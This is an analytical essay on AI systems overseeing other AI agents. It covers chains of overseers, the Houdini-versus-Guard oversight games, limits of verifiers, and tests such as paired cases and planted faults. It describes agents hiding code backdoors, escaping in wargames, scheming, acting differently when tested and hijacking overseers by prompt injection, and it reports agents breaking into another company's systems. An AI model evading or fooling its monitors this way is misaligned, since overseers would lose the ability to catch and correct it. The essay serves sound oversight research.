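The hardest part of a chain is the handover from one overseer to the next. An overseer can test its successor only on tasks whose results it can check, but must then trust it with tasks whose results it can't. A successor that did well on the test may do badly afterwards, either because the new tasks are too hard for it or because it behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Supporters of chains reply that an overseer has little new to judge if each successor is only slightly stronger, but smaller steps also require more handovers, and each one could fail.

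### Hierarchies that work from summaries

In a hierarchy of overseers, most of the information that gets lost is lost on the way up. If 50 agents each issue ten commands a second, an overseer at the top would have to read 500 a second. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that people who supervise many agents cannot read long sequences of decisions in full, so they need summaries of the agents' goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. An AI overseer can read more than a person, but it too has limits. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) therefore gives each level "a bounded compression of the level below", and the most capable model reads only the most compressed account. This saves money, because the most capable model is usually the most expensive to run, but it also means that what that model learns depends on what the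 weakest models include in their summaries.

Suppose the agent's log shows that billing opened the table "customers_old" one night and, a few lines later, that the agent deleted it the next day. The first overseer reports that the agent has deleted 14 unused tables. The next one reports that the clean-up is complete and has freed 40 gigabytes. The system at the top may know far more about databases than either of them, but it can't use that knowledge to spot the mistake because the report it receives doesn't mention billing. The line about billing would reach it only if the first overseer recognised that the line mattered, and an overseer that could do that could have blocked the deletion itself.

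Suppose the crucial detail survives each summary 30% of the time. The three layers together would then miss about 7% of harmful actions, compared with 0.1% if every layer had all the facts. The bottom layer alone misses 10%, so the two stronger layers above it add very little.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents share a task, the reasoning behind a decision may be spread over several agents and the handoffs between them, so no single log contains all of it. A reviewer has to piece together what the whole system did, even if each agent keeps a clear record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a group of agents can fail because one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or does not ask for information it needs itself.

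Summaries also make the informed oversight problem worse. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a coding agent proposes to rewrite part of the login software and finds a hidden fault that the rewrite would expose. The chief executive who supervises it can't read the code and would learn of the fault only when customers complained. An AI overseer that reads only summaries is in the same position, however much it knows about software.

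Instructions lose something on the way down too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a line of agents in which each passes the work to the next. If each handover loses a share ε of what the user intended, the share lost after k handovers is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With a loss of 3% at each handover, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The book also recommends a rule that nobody may delegate more authority than they have, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding but does not correct it. The formula treats every loss as permanent, but an agent that can ask the user what they meant may recover some of what was lost.

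Designers can make summaries less dangerous. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, every number in a report comes with the name of its source file, so someone can trace it. Each piece of work starts at the lowest level that could plausibly do it, and a reviewer one level up checks it. The reviewer returns failed work with comments and moves it up a level only if it fails again.

An overseer at the top could also read a random 2% of the raw logs. It would have only a 2% chance of finding a harmful action that happened once, but an 87% chance of finding at least one instance of a habit that showed up in 100 separate logs. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a lower overseer keeps making the same mistake, but they are unlikely to prevent a single disaster.

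A fixed rule can send any action that could cause a disaster to a higher overseer, whatever the lower one thinks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system for medical questions that has several tiers of AI reviewers and refers some cases to a clinician. It often did so even when its agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because it had rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible because an overseer that lacks a fact is often still confident. The database company could similarly send every deletion to a higher overseer, with the raw log attached.

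There is some evidence that layers of overseers can help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a study by Kale and others, weaker models could oversee stronger agents when the researchers arranged the monitors in a hierarchy or had them work through the record in sequence. The same study found that checking everything does not necessarily catch more if the number of human reviewers stays fixed, because each case gets less attention.

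### Four games between an overseer and an agent

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify oversight by chains of AI systems. They began with single steps in the chain, having language models play four games in which an agent, called Houdini, tries to outwit an overseer, called the Guard.

- Mafia. Five villagers, who act as overseers, try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes before it eliminates too many of them.
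- Debate. The overseer is the judge, who picks a winner after three rounds.
- Backdoor Code. The agent alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result for one input of the agent's choice. The overseer reads the program and decides whether it contains hidden behaviour.
- Wargames. In a story about a fictional AI company, the agent tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and rules on whether the agent got out.

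The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an agent. If the overseer's rating is O and the agent's is A, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

An overseer wins half its games against an opponent with the same rating, one in eleven (about 9%) against an opponent rated 400 points higher, and ten in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points lower.

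They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, g, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a curve in three parts. A model below some level g₁ can't really play, so its skill stays at a floor, E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line,

E₁ + m(g − g₁),

where the slope m measures how much an extra point of general ability adds to skill at the game. Above g₂ skill is constant again, because there is nothing left to learn. They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns to add between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the total to 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Once a model has found this strategy, greater intelligence is no further use to it, and the results roughly followed the expected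 curve.

The four oversight games had very different slopes. The last column of the table shows the chance that a chain of overseers succeeds when the final agent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseers' skill as ability rises | Agents' skill as ability rises | Modelled success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
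| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest score, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, an overseer that played at random would almost never win.

These percentages are predictions, because nobody ran a chain. The researchers fitted lines to the results of single games, extended them and calculated how a chain would perform. The 14 models they used had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the gap between any two was at most 274 points, and a 400-point gap is larger than any in the games.

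The extension matters most for Backdoor Code. In the games played, even the strongest agents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger agents did better because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. That advantage should stop growing once nearly every backdoor works, and if it does, 10% is too pessimistic for this game. But the backdoors were simple, and people could often spot them. A real attacker could spread one over several files, which would make it harder for an overseer to find.

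Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They told the models to be deceptive, whereas a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. Playing an AI that escapes in a story is very different from escaping. The debates leave out the possibility that both debaters cooperate to fool the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability. In a real chain, the result of one step could affect the next. The models are also from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

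### When more steps help

The mathematics of the chain is more useful than the four percentages, because anyone can put in better figures. Let G be the capability gap between the first overseer and the final agent, and let D be the final agent's lead over the first overseer in skill at the game. D can be smaller than G, or even negative, if the game favours overseers. Divide the gap into n equal steps. If both slopes are 1, so that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for overseers and agents alike, the chance that every step succeeds is

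(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

D − G is the agent's lead in the game when agent and overseer have the same general ability. G/n is the extra lead the agent gets from being one step stronger. The results for a capability gap of 400 points are as follows.

| Steps | Final agent 400 points behind in the game | Equal in the game | 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
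| 2 | 94.0% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

In the middle column, the final agent is only as good at the game as the first overseer, despite its greater general ability. With a single step, the overseer therefore wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces an agent closer to it in general ability, and so 200 points weaker than it at the game. Each overseer wins 76% of the time, and the probability that both win is 57.7%. With three steps, each overseer wins 82% of the time, but the probability that all three win is slightly lower than 57.7%.

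In the right-hand column, an agent and an overseer with the same general ability are equally good at the game. Each overseer therefore faces an agent at least as skilled as itself, however small the steps are. Its chance of success at any step is at most 50%, and each extra step multiplies the overall chance by a number below one half.

Adding steps to a chain of overseers narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the agent it supervises. This helps only if an overseer has a large enough advantage over an agent of equal ability to outweigh the extra chances to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when an overseer and an agent of equal ability are equally likely to win, and also when the game is extremely hard for the overseer.

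If the overseer's advantage is very large, a chain can succeed far more often than a single step. Suppose the final agent is 2,000 points more capable than the first overseer in general but only 400 points ahead in the game. One step succeeds 9% of the time, while five steps succeed 99.5% of the time. But this requires a game in which an overseer loses to an agent of its own ability only about once in 10,000 attempts. Checking a mathematical proof might meet that requirement, but judging a plan whose effects appear months later almost certainly wouldn't.

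Even a good chain has to work again and again if companies keep building new systems. Suppose that each round fails with probability p, that a failure is permanent, and that rounds occur at intervals of τ. The time after which control is as likely to be lost as kept, its half-life, is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

At 10% failure per round, the half-life is about 6.6 rounds. If a company replaced its most capable system every four months, that would be a little over two years. A half-life of 1,000 rounds would require a failure rate of about 0.07% per round.

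### Later tests of single steps

Nobody seems to have published a test of a whole chain since, but newer experiments on single steps provide evidence about whether overseers keep an advantage as agents improve.

*FormalJudge* (2026) had four Qwen-2.5 models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, each judge the work of all four. Each judge looked for deception in 400 records of an agent's behaviour, half of which contained it. When language models judged by themselves, their accuracy fell substantially as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. This differs from Backdoor Code, where stronger agents were no better at hiding what they had done. The paper's method, which adds formal verification to the language model, had its biggest lead over the other judges when the agents were largest. This result gives some support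 to the idea that an overseer's advantage depends more on how it checks than on its size.

The capability gap may matter less for errors that don't involve deception. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model can be used to detect another's errors. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, a checker of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they could answer more of the questions correctly. On school mathematics, the results showed no clear trend with checker strength. None of the tests involved a model deceiving its checker, so the results don't show how well the checkers would detect errors in that case.

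### Can an agent always evade a weaker verifier?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no arrangement of AI overseers can guarantee safety, because any verifier is either too weak for the job or impossible for anyone to verify.

A weak verifier checks how a system behaves on a fixed list of inputs. If the system is changed so that it misbehaves only on one input outside that list, the verifier gets the same results and gives the same verdict. Any verifier that finishes can check only finitely many inputs, so there is always such an input. The paper extends this to systems that keep changing. If the lists are known in advance and the verifier accepts any system that passes, there is a series of versions that all pass their checks and are all unsafe, even if the list grows with each version.

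Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier strong enough to represent everything the system might do has to be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being a reliable verifier is such a property, so if the verifier can also rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell in advance whether it will still be reliable after its next change. Each verifier added above it has the same problem. A finite tower of verifiers therefore always has an unverified system at the top, and extending the tower forever would still leave every level unverified.

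The evasion argument is simple and correct, and it shows that a company should not expect certainty from a fixed set of tests or from adding more overseers of the same kind. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that there is no safe position between the two kinds of verifier, but the proofs don't establish that.

They assume that the list of inputs is fixed in advance. A verifier could instead choose inputs at random after the system is finished. If the system misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests have a 99.3% chance of exposing it. If it misbehaves on one input in a million, the chance is only 0.05%, so random tests can show that a system probably misbehaves rarely, but cannot prove that it never does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a related approach, in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes several checks, each with a limited chance of passing a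 false claim. If that chance were one in four and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks about one time in a thousand. The verifier is still weaker than the model and can still be wrong, but it is possible to calculate how often.

The evasion proof also covers only verifiers that judge by behaviour. A verifier can instead read the program, or refuse to accept it without a proof. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a programmer can still prove that a particular one is correct, as Sha required for the slow sorting program in his Simplex example. A verifier that requires a proof will reject many safe programs because nobody has found one. These false blocks are a drawback, but they don't make its approvals any less reliable, although Gumbau Mezquita counts rejecting a system whose behaviour was entirely correct as a reason not to trust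 a verifier. The better objection is that, in practice, nobody can yet prove anything close to "this system is safe" about a large neural network.

An overseer that watches an agent at work has an easier job than one that certifies it in advance. It has to judge only the actions the agent proposes, and an input that would make the agent misbehave may never occur. The monitor in a Simplex car, for example, doesn't have to predict what the complex controller would do on every road. This helps only if the overseer can recognise a harmful action, and no theorem about lists of inputs can show whether it can.

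The argument about towers doesn't show that an adequate verifier must itself be an artificial general intelligence in the usual sense. Almost every ordinary programming language is Turing-complete, so a verifier can be Turing-complete and still be far less capable than the system it checks. The theorem also assumes that every overseer keeps rewriting itself, which a company can forbid. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle check an unchanging system in one fixed, finite setting, though the check might take impossibly long.

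The proofs show that some possible program is unsafe and still passes the checks, but they don't show that training would produce one, or how likely evasion is. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a real system ever evades its verifier is an empirical question. Evasion will be more likely if the agent looks for its overseer's blind spots than if it makes ordinary mistakes. It will also be more likely if the same attack works on several layers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that AI systems that monitor others face the same risks as the systems they monitor. For instance, a prompt injection could take over the agent and then the overseer that reads the agent's log.

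### Deferring to AI systems

Companies are handing oversight to AI systems before anyone has settled these questions. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They identified a core gap in that research, which is that nobody has verified whether the AI systems that act as overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers want. The gap is growing because leading developers now use AI widely in their own research, including to evaluate and oversee other models. This may make it hard for the people in charge to understand how their oversight works. The group also warned that companies could use better oversight methods to build systems beyond what people can monitor.

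If people will eventually have to rely on AI systems for such work, they have to decide when to start. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, considers the extreme case. Deference here means that AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle the risks from other AI projects, and make the strategic decisions, while people keep the final say over long-term questions such as how the world should be governed.

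Redwood Research argues that people should defer only to systems slightly above the minimum capability the job requires. That minimum is high, because the systems would have to be good at safety research, strategy and confused conceptual questions where their work is hard to check, and have sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent. A system below that level would make serious mistakes even if its intentions were good.

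There is also a case for a maximum level of capability. More capable systems are harder to oversee and contain, and are more likely to be schemers, which pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. Redwood Research would therefore start with systems qualitatively no more capable than the best human experts. These might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so the cap would slow work less than it seems to. Redwood Research argues that beyond a certain point, extra capability makes it harder for people to know what they are trusting, whereas the earlier argument that authority must match understanding would favour the most capable overseer available.

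This plan is also a chain, since each generation of AI systems builds and checks the next. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference," where the first systems, if good enough, make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, and those do the same, so that early flaws shrink. The chain model of Engels and colleagues does not include this kind of improvement.

Suppose the first round has a 10% chance of failing permanently. If the risk stays at 10% each round, control will probably be lost within seven rounds. If the risk halves each round, the chance of never failing is about 81%. If it instead grows by half each round, because the new systems are harder to check, control will probably be lost within four.

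Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. It guesses, with a question mark beside the figure, that given a good start the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other AI projects. It is also unsure how much extra safety work each generation would need, which could be negligible or ten times the work of making the systems more capable.

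The estimate depends on a large assumption, because the essay mostly sets aside scheming as a separate problem, along with anything else that could make tests of behaviour misleading, such as a system acting differently because it knows it is being tested. These failures matter most in a chain of overseers, because a schemer that passed the first check would go on to choose and approve every system after it. Redwood Research itself says that deferring in a hurry would carry huge risks and that it would much prefer more time. It also says that partial deference, in which people hand over some tasks and keep control of the rest, is likely to matter well before full deference.

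## Testing an overseer's understanding and setting its authority

A long record of good verdicts is weak evidence that an overseer understands its domain. In the invented company, where one command in 200 is harmful, an overseer that allows everything is right 99.5% of the time. To learn more, the company has to create situations where habit and understanding lead to different verdicts. Researchers have developed such tests for other AI systems, and a company could adapt most of them.

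### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The training data consisted of sequences of turns between pairs of intersections and included no map. Nearly every turn suggested by a network trained on shortest routes was legal, and 97% of its routes for new trips were the shortest possible. A small program could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity 91% of the time. By the usual standards, these results showed that the network had learned the street map.

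The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The first measured whether the network treated the same onward routes as possible after two different routes to the same intersection, when the driver's destination was also the same. The network scored 0.10 on a scale where a true map scores 1. The second measured whether, after two routes to different places, the network recognised the onward routes that were possible from only one of them. It recognised 20% of these. When the researchers drew the maps implied by the networks' directions, they found streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

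These faults became visible when the network had to leave its planned route. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. A network trained on random drives did much better, completing 97% of its routes even when random turns replaced half of its own. That network was also larger and had far more data, but it had presumably seen many more of the places where a driver can end up by mistake. An overseer trained only on the logs of competent agents may have the same gap as the first network, because those logs contain few of the situations where an overseer is most needed.

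### Orbits without gravity

A network can also reveal what it has learned by how it takes up a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all. They then gave it a small number of examples of a new quantity, the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

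F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The network predicted the force poorly, although a few examples should have been enough if it had worked out the mechanics behind the orbits. The researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and they found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

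The general method, called an inductive bias probe, repeats this with many small sets of examples. In the simplest case, with yes-or-no answers, it produces two scores. The first is how often the network gives the same answer for two inputs that represent the same state of the world. The second is how often it gives different answers for inputs that represent different states. A network that always answers "yes" gets full marks on the first and zero on the second, as would an overseer that blocks everything.

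Networks trained on the board game Othello chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. But on new tasks they tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had kept roughly as much information about the board as they needed for the next move. Richens and colleagues' theorem about systems that look one step ahead gives a reason to expect this.

A company could run a version of the probe on its overseer by inventing a harmless new policy, such as keeping tables in use on fast disks. Without stating the policy, the testers show the overseer ten tables with the correct disk for each, then ask about a hundred more. If the overseer sorts the new tables by which programs read them, it has picked up the distinction that also matters for deletions. If it puts "customers_old" on a slow disk, it is probably judging by the name. Nobody seems to have published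 such a test of an AI overseer.

The orbit network had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about large commercial models. The 2024 paper tested language models on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often accepted further clues after one set that it rejected after the other, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, and someone would have to repeat the test on them to know how they do.

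Both methods also require testers who know the true state of the world. They can therefore show that an overseer lacks a model of something people understand well, such as which programs read a table, but can't confirm that it understands something nobody else does. Richens and colleagues' method can recover a system's estimates from its choices without that knowledge, but someone still needs the true probabilities to check whether the estimates are accurate.

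### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures whether a system can learn an unfamiliar environment. The system plays small games without being told the rules or the aim. It has to work these out by trying different actions, then use what it has learned on harder levels. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

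According to the foundation's reports, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at the release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The claim that current systems could not learn a new environment was reasonable in March but false by September, at least for environments of this size. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions, though developers can train them on similar games.

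The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software around a model that passes it information, manages its memory and carries out its actions. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. A change of harness was therefore worth 37 points to the same model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, treat this kind of dependence as general. They write the thing to be tested as

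S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the person or institution that delegates the authority. A company should likewise test its overseer with the prompt, memory and records it will have at work, and test it again when any of these change.

Even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that an AI can be trusted as an overseer. A player can learn from its mistakes because they only use up some of its actions. The database overseer could also learn by mistake that billing needs "customers_old", but only by letting the agent delete it. The games also contain the information a player needs to solve them, whereas an overseer may need a fact from a company file that it can't open. And nobody in the games is trying to deceive the player, as a supervised agent might try to deceive its overseer.

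Testers could still use the idea behind the games. They could give the overseer an hour of full read-only access to a copy of a system it has never seen. The overseer would then predict the results of fifty commands, and the testers would run them on the copy. This would measure whether it can learn enough about a new system to predict the effects of commands without first doing damage.

### Do language models understand?

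The philosophical dispute about symbols and meaning continues, but in 2026 people argue more about what the models can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Sceptics can point to the taxi and orbit experiments, in which networks predicted almost perfectly without a coherent model of the city or the physics. On this view, a language model is a very large collection of local rules and will fail where no rule fits.

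Their opponents can cite Richens and colleagues' proof that a system competent at enough long goals must contain information about how its environment works. They can also point to ARC-AGI-3, where a system has no stored rule for identifying the aim of a new game. OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measured Astra's score of 99.9%, says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

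The sceptics seem to have lost the argument about novelty, but their case about coherence is stronger. A high score in a game does not show whether the player has one consistent model or a set of rules that happened to be enough. Their opponents could reply that people often work this way too, and a taxi driver who knows Manhattan well might draw a poor map of it. That seems fair, but the driver can usually find a way around a closed street. A decision about authority should depend mainly on whether the overseer can still judge correctly when the facts change, and a company can test that before the dispute is settled.

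### Pairs that differ in one fact

The most direct way to test an overseer's understanding is to write pairs of cases that read almost alike but differ in one fact that changes the right verdict. The testers can build several such pairs from the command to delete "customers_old", keeping the command identical in every case.

| Version | What the overseer can find out | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
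| A | Billing reads the table every night | Block |
| B | Billing moved to a new table in March, and nothing reads the old one | Allow |
| C | The only program listed as a reader is one the company switched off in May | Allow |
| D | No program reads the table directly, but billing runs a saved query that draws on it | Block |
| E | As in A, but the agent has added a note that calls the table obsolete | Block |

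An overseer passes a pair only if it gets both verdicts right. If it always blocks, it gets A right and B wrong, so half its verdicts are right but it passes no pairs. If it tosses a coin for each verdict, it passes a quarter of the pairs. In general, an overseer that blocks a share h of harmful commands and a share f of harmless ones passes a share h(1 − f) of the pairs, if its two verdicts are independent.

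An overseer could pass A and B just by looking for the word "billing" in the list of readers. C and D are meant to catch this shortcut. In C the list has an entry but the table is safe to delete, and in D the list is empty but the deletion would do harm. A and E differ in a detail that should not affect the verdict, so an overseer that changes its verdict is probably trusting the agent's description. These comparisons test the same two requirements as Vafa and colleagues' probes, that a system should treat equal states alike and distinguish states that differ.

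The testers need a fair number of pairs. An overseer that passes 80% of pairs in the long run would pass 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so 20 out of 20 is good evidence that it does better than 80%. The testers also have to avoid accidental clues. For example, if the harmful version is always the longer one, an overseer could pass by judging length.

Paired cases test whether an overseer uses a fact correctly. If the testers give the overseer the fact, they don't learn whether it would have looked for it. To find out, they can repeat the test with the fact in a settings file that the overseer is allowed to open but that nobody mentions. Paired cases also cover only the facts that the testers thought of, and the testers may well have overlooked the annual report that the accounts department runs in January.

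### Planted faults

Paired cases show what kind of mistake an overseer makes. The company can estimate how often the overseer misses harmful commands by planting some and counting how many get through.

Suppose the overseer catches all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of m at which this chance is 5%, which is

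m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

"Probably" here means with 95% confidence. An overseer that misses 1% or more of planted faults would complete 300 trials without a miss at most about 5% of the time. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials with only one miss to lower it to 1%. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. Anthropic's miss rate of 17% for auto mode came from 52 overeager actions, and a standard calculation puts the true rate between about 9% and 30%.

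A miss rate of 1% may still be too high. If the database agent issues 10,000 commands a day and 50 are harmful, the overseer will miss one harmful command every two days. At 0.1%, it will miss one about every 20 days, but showing that the miss rate is that low takes 3,000 planted faults.

All of this holds only if the real cases resemble the planted ones. Suppose one harmful command in ten is of a kind that nobody planted, and the overseer misses half of those. Its real miss rate is then at least 5%, and more trials of the planted kinds would not reveal this. The trials must also be independent. If the testers make 300 faults by changing the names in 30 basic cases, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, which cannot support a limit on the miss rate below 9.5%. If they improve the overseer after it misses some faults, they need to test it on new ones, because a perfect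 score on the old ones mainly shows that they fixed those misses.

An overseer may also recognise a planted fault as a test and be more careful than usual. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track whether models in training notice that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which a run must stop. The database company could mix planted commands into the agent's real ones and have a separate system discard any planted command that the overseer allows. To check whether the planted commands are recognisable, it could ask another model to pick them out. If that model can, the overseer probably can too.

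The same overseer can give different verdicts on the same command, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, on which systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it every time. This is a serious problem if an agent can try again, because an overseer that misses a command 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of letting it through at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers should submit each fault several times and count it as a miss if it gets through even once.

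### Passing on hard cases

An overseer with limited understanding is much safer if it recognises the cases it can't judge and refers them to a person or a better-informed system. To test this, the company can let the overseer answer "allow", "block" or "refer", and look at which cases it refers.

Suppose an overseer would get 5% of cases wrong if it decided them all. If it refers a tenth of them at random, it will still get about 5% of the rest wrong. If the tenth it refers contains four-fifths of its errors, the remaining errors amount to 1% of all cases, and its error rate on the 90% it decides falls to about 1.1%. The number of referrals is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the overseer can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

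The test should include commands that look ordinary but that nobody could judge from the facts provided, such as deleting "customers_old" when the dependency records haven't been updated for a year. It should also include commands that look strange but are easy to judge, such as deleting an empty table with a Lojban name. An overseer that allows the first command and refers the second is reacting to strangeness rather than to missing information.

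The company must have enough people to review the commands that the overseer refers to them. If the overseer refers 10% of 10,000 commands a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 83 hours a day. At 1%, one person could do them in a long working day. The company also has to decide what happens to a command when no reviewer responds.

OpenAI described its monitoring system in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), simple classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a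 likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for whatever it monitors.

The rule that doubt leads to a pause is good because a late answer does not count as approval. But up to an hour may pass before the pause, and an agent that issues ten commands a second can issue 36,000 in that time. The arrangement suits a sealed environment, where the model can do only limited damage while people decide. The database company would have to hold a referred deletion until someone had reviewed it.

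### Which results justify which powers

Zhu and Cai propose a rule they call justified delegation. A company should widen what a system may do only where it has evidence that the system's authority has limits, someone will detect failures, the company can recover from them, and people keep suitable control. The company should also be able to trace where instructions and data came from. Zhu and Cai present the rule as a guide to judgement, not a score anyone could certify. They find that developers' documentation is more convincing on new ways for AI systems to act than on ways to check or undo those actions.

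The tests above can provide part of that evidence for an overseer. No standard specifies which powers an overseer should have given its test results. The table below shows one reasonable scheme.

| Power | Results that could justify it | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Complete records that the agent cannot change | Gaps in the records |
| Flag | Finds planted faults that existing alarms miss, with few enough alerts for staff to read | Staff stop reading the alerts |
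| Block | Passes paired cases, and its misses and false blocks cost less than a fixed rule would | A rise in either kind of error |
| Direct | Predicts the results of its own instructions on a copy of the system, including after unexpected changes | An instruction has an effect it did not predict |
| Reward or train | Stays accurate while an agent learns from its scores | Scores rise but independently checked quality does not |
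| Appoint a successor | None of these tests is enough | – |

To decide whether an overseer should have the power to block, evaluators put its figures for misses and false blocks into the earlier cost formula and check whether it does better than a rule.

An overseer that directs an agent chooses the actions itself, so testing it on the agent's commands is not enough. The detours in the taxi experiment suggest a better test. Testers let the overseer direct a migration on a copy of the database. At a few points they cause an event it did not order, such as a failed transfer, and check whether it still gets the data to the right place.

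Wang's experiments showed that testing an overseer on a fixed set of cases is not enough to justify letting it reward another system in training. The company also has to run a trial of that training and keep some correct answers that neither system sees.

An overseer could advise on its successor, but a good record on paired cases and planted faults would be no reason to let it decide.

Before granting the overseer any authority, the company can have it give verdicts that have no effect while the old arrangement continues. This needs few resources and uses real cases, but it is slow. If one command in 200 is harmful, the company has to record 60,000 commands to see about 300 harmful ones, and someone has to identify them. The company can then extend the overseer's authority gradually, perhaps starting with tables that have backups. OpenAI similarly moves its models from sealed research environments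 to use by staff and then to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before each move.

### Taking a power back

People should make any decision to widen an overseer's authority, but a fixed rule can withdraw it, because a wrong withdrawal usually causes only delay. The company could keep planting 20 faults a week and suspend the overseer's power to approve commands if it misses two or more in one week. An overseer with a true miss rate of 1% would fail this check in about 1.7% of weeks, or about once every 14 months. If its miss rate rose to 20%, it would fail in 93% of weeks. Twenty faults are too few to reveal a rise from 1% to 2%, so the company would have to combine the results of many months to detect one.

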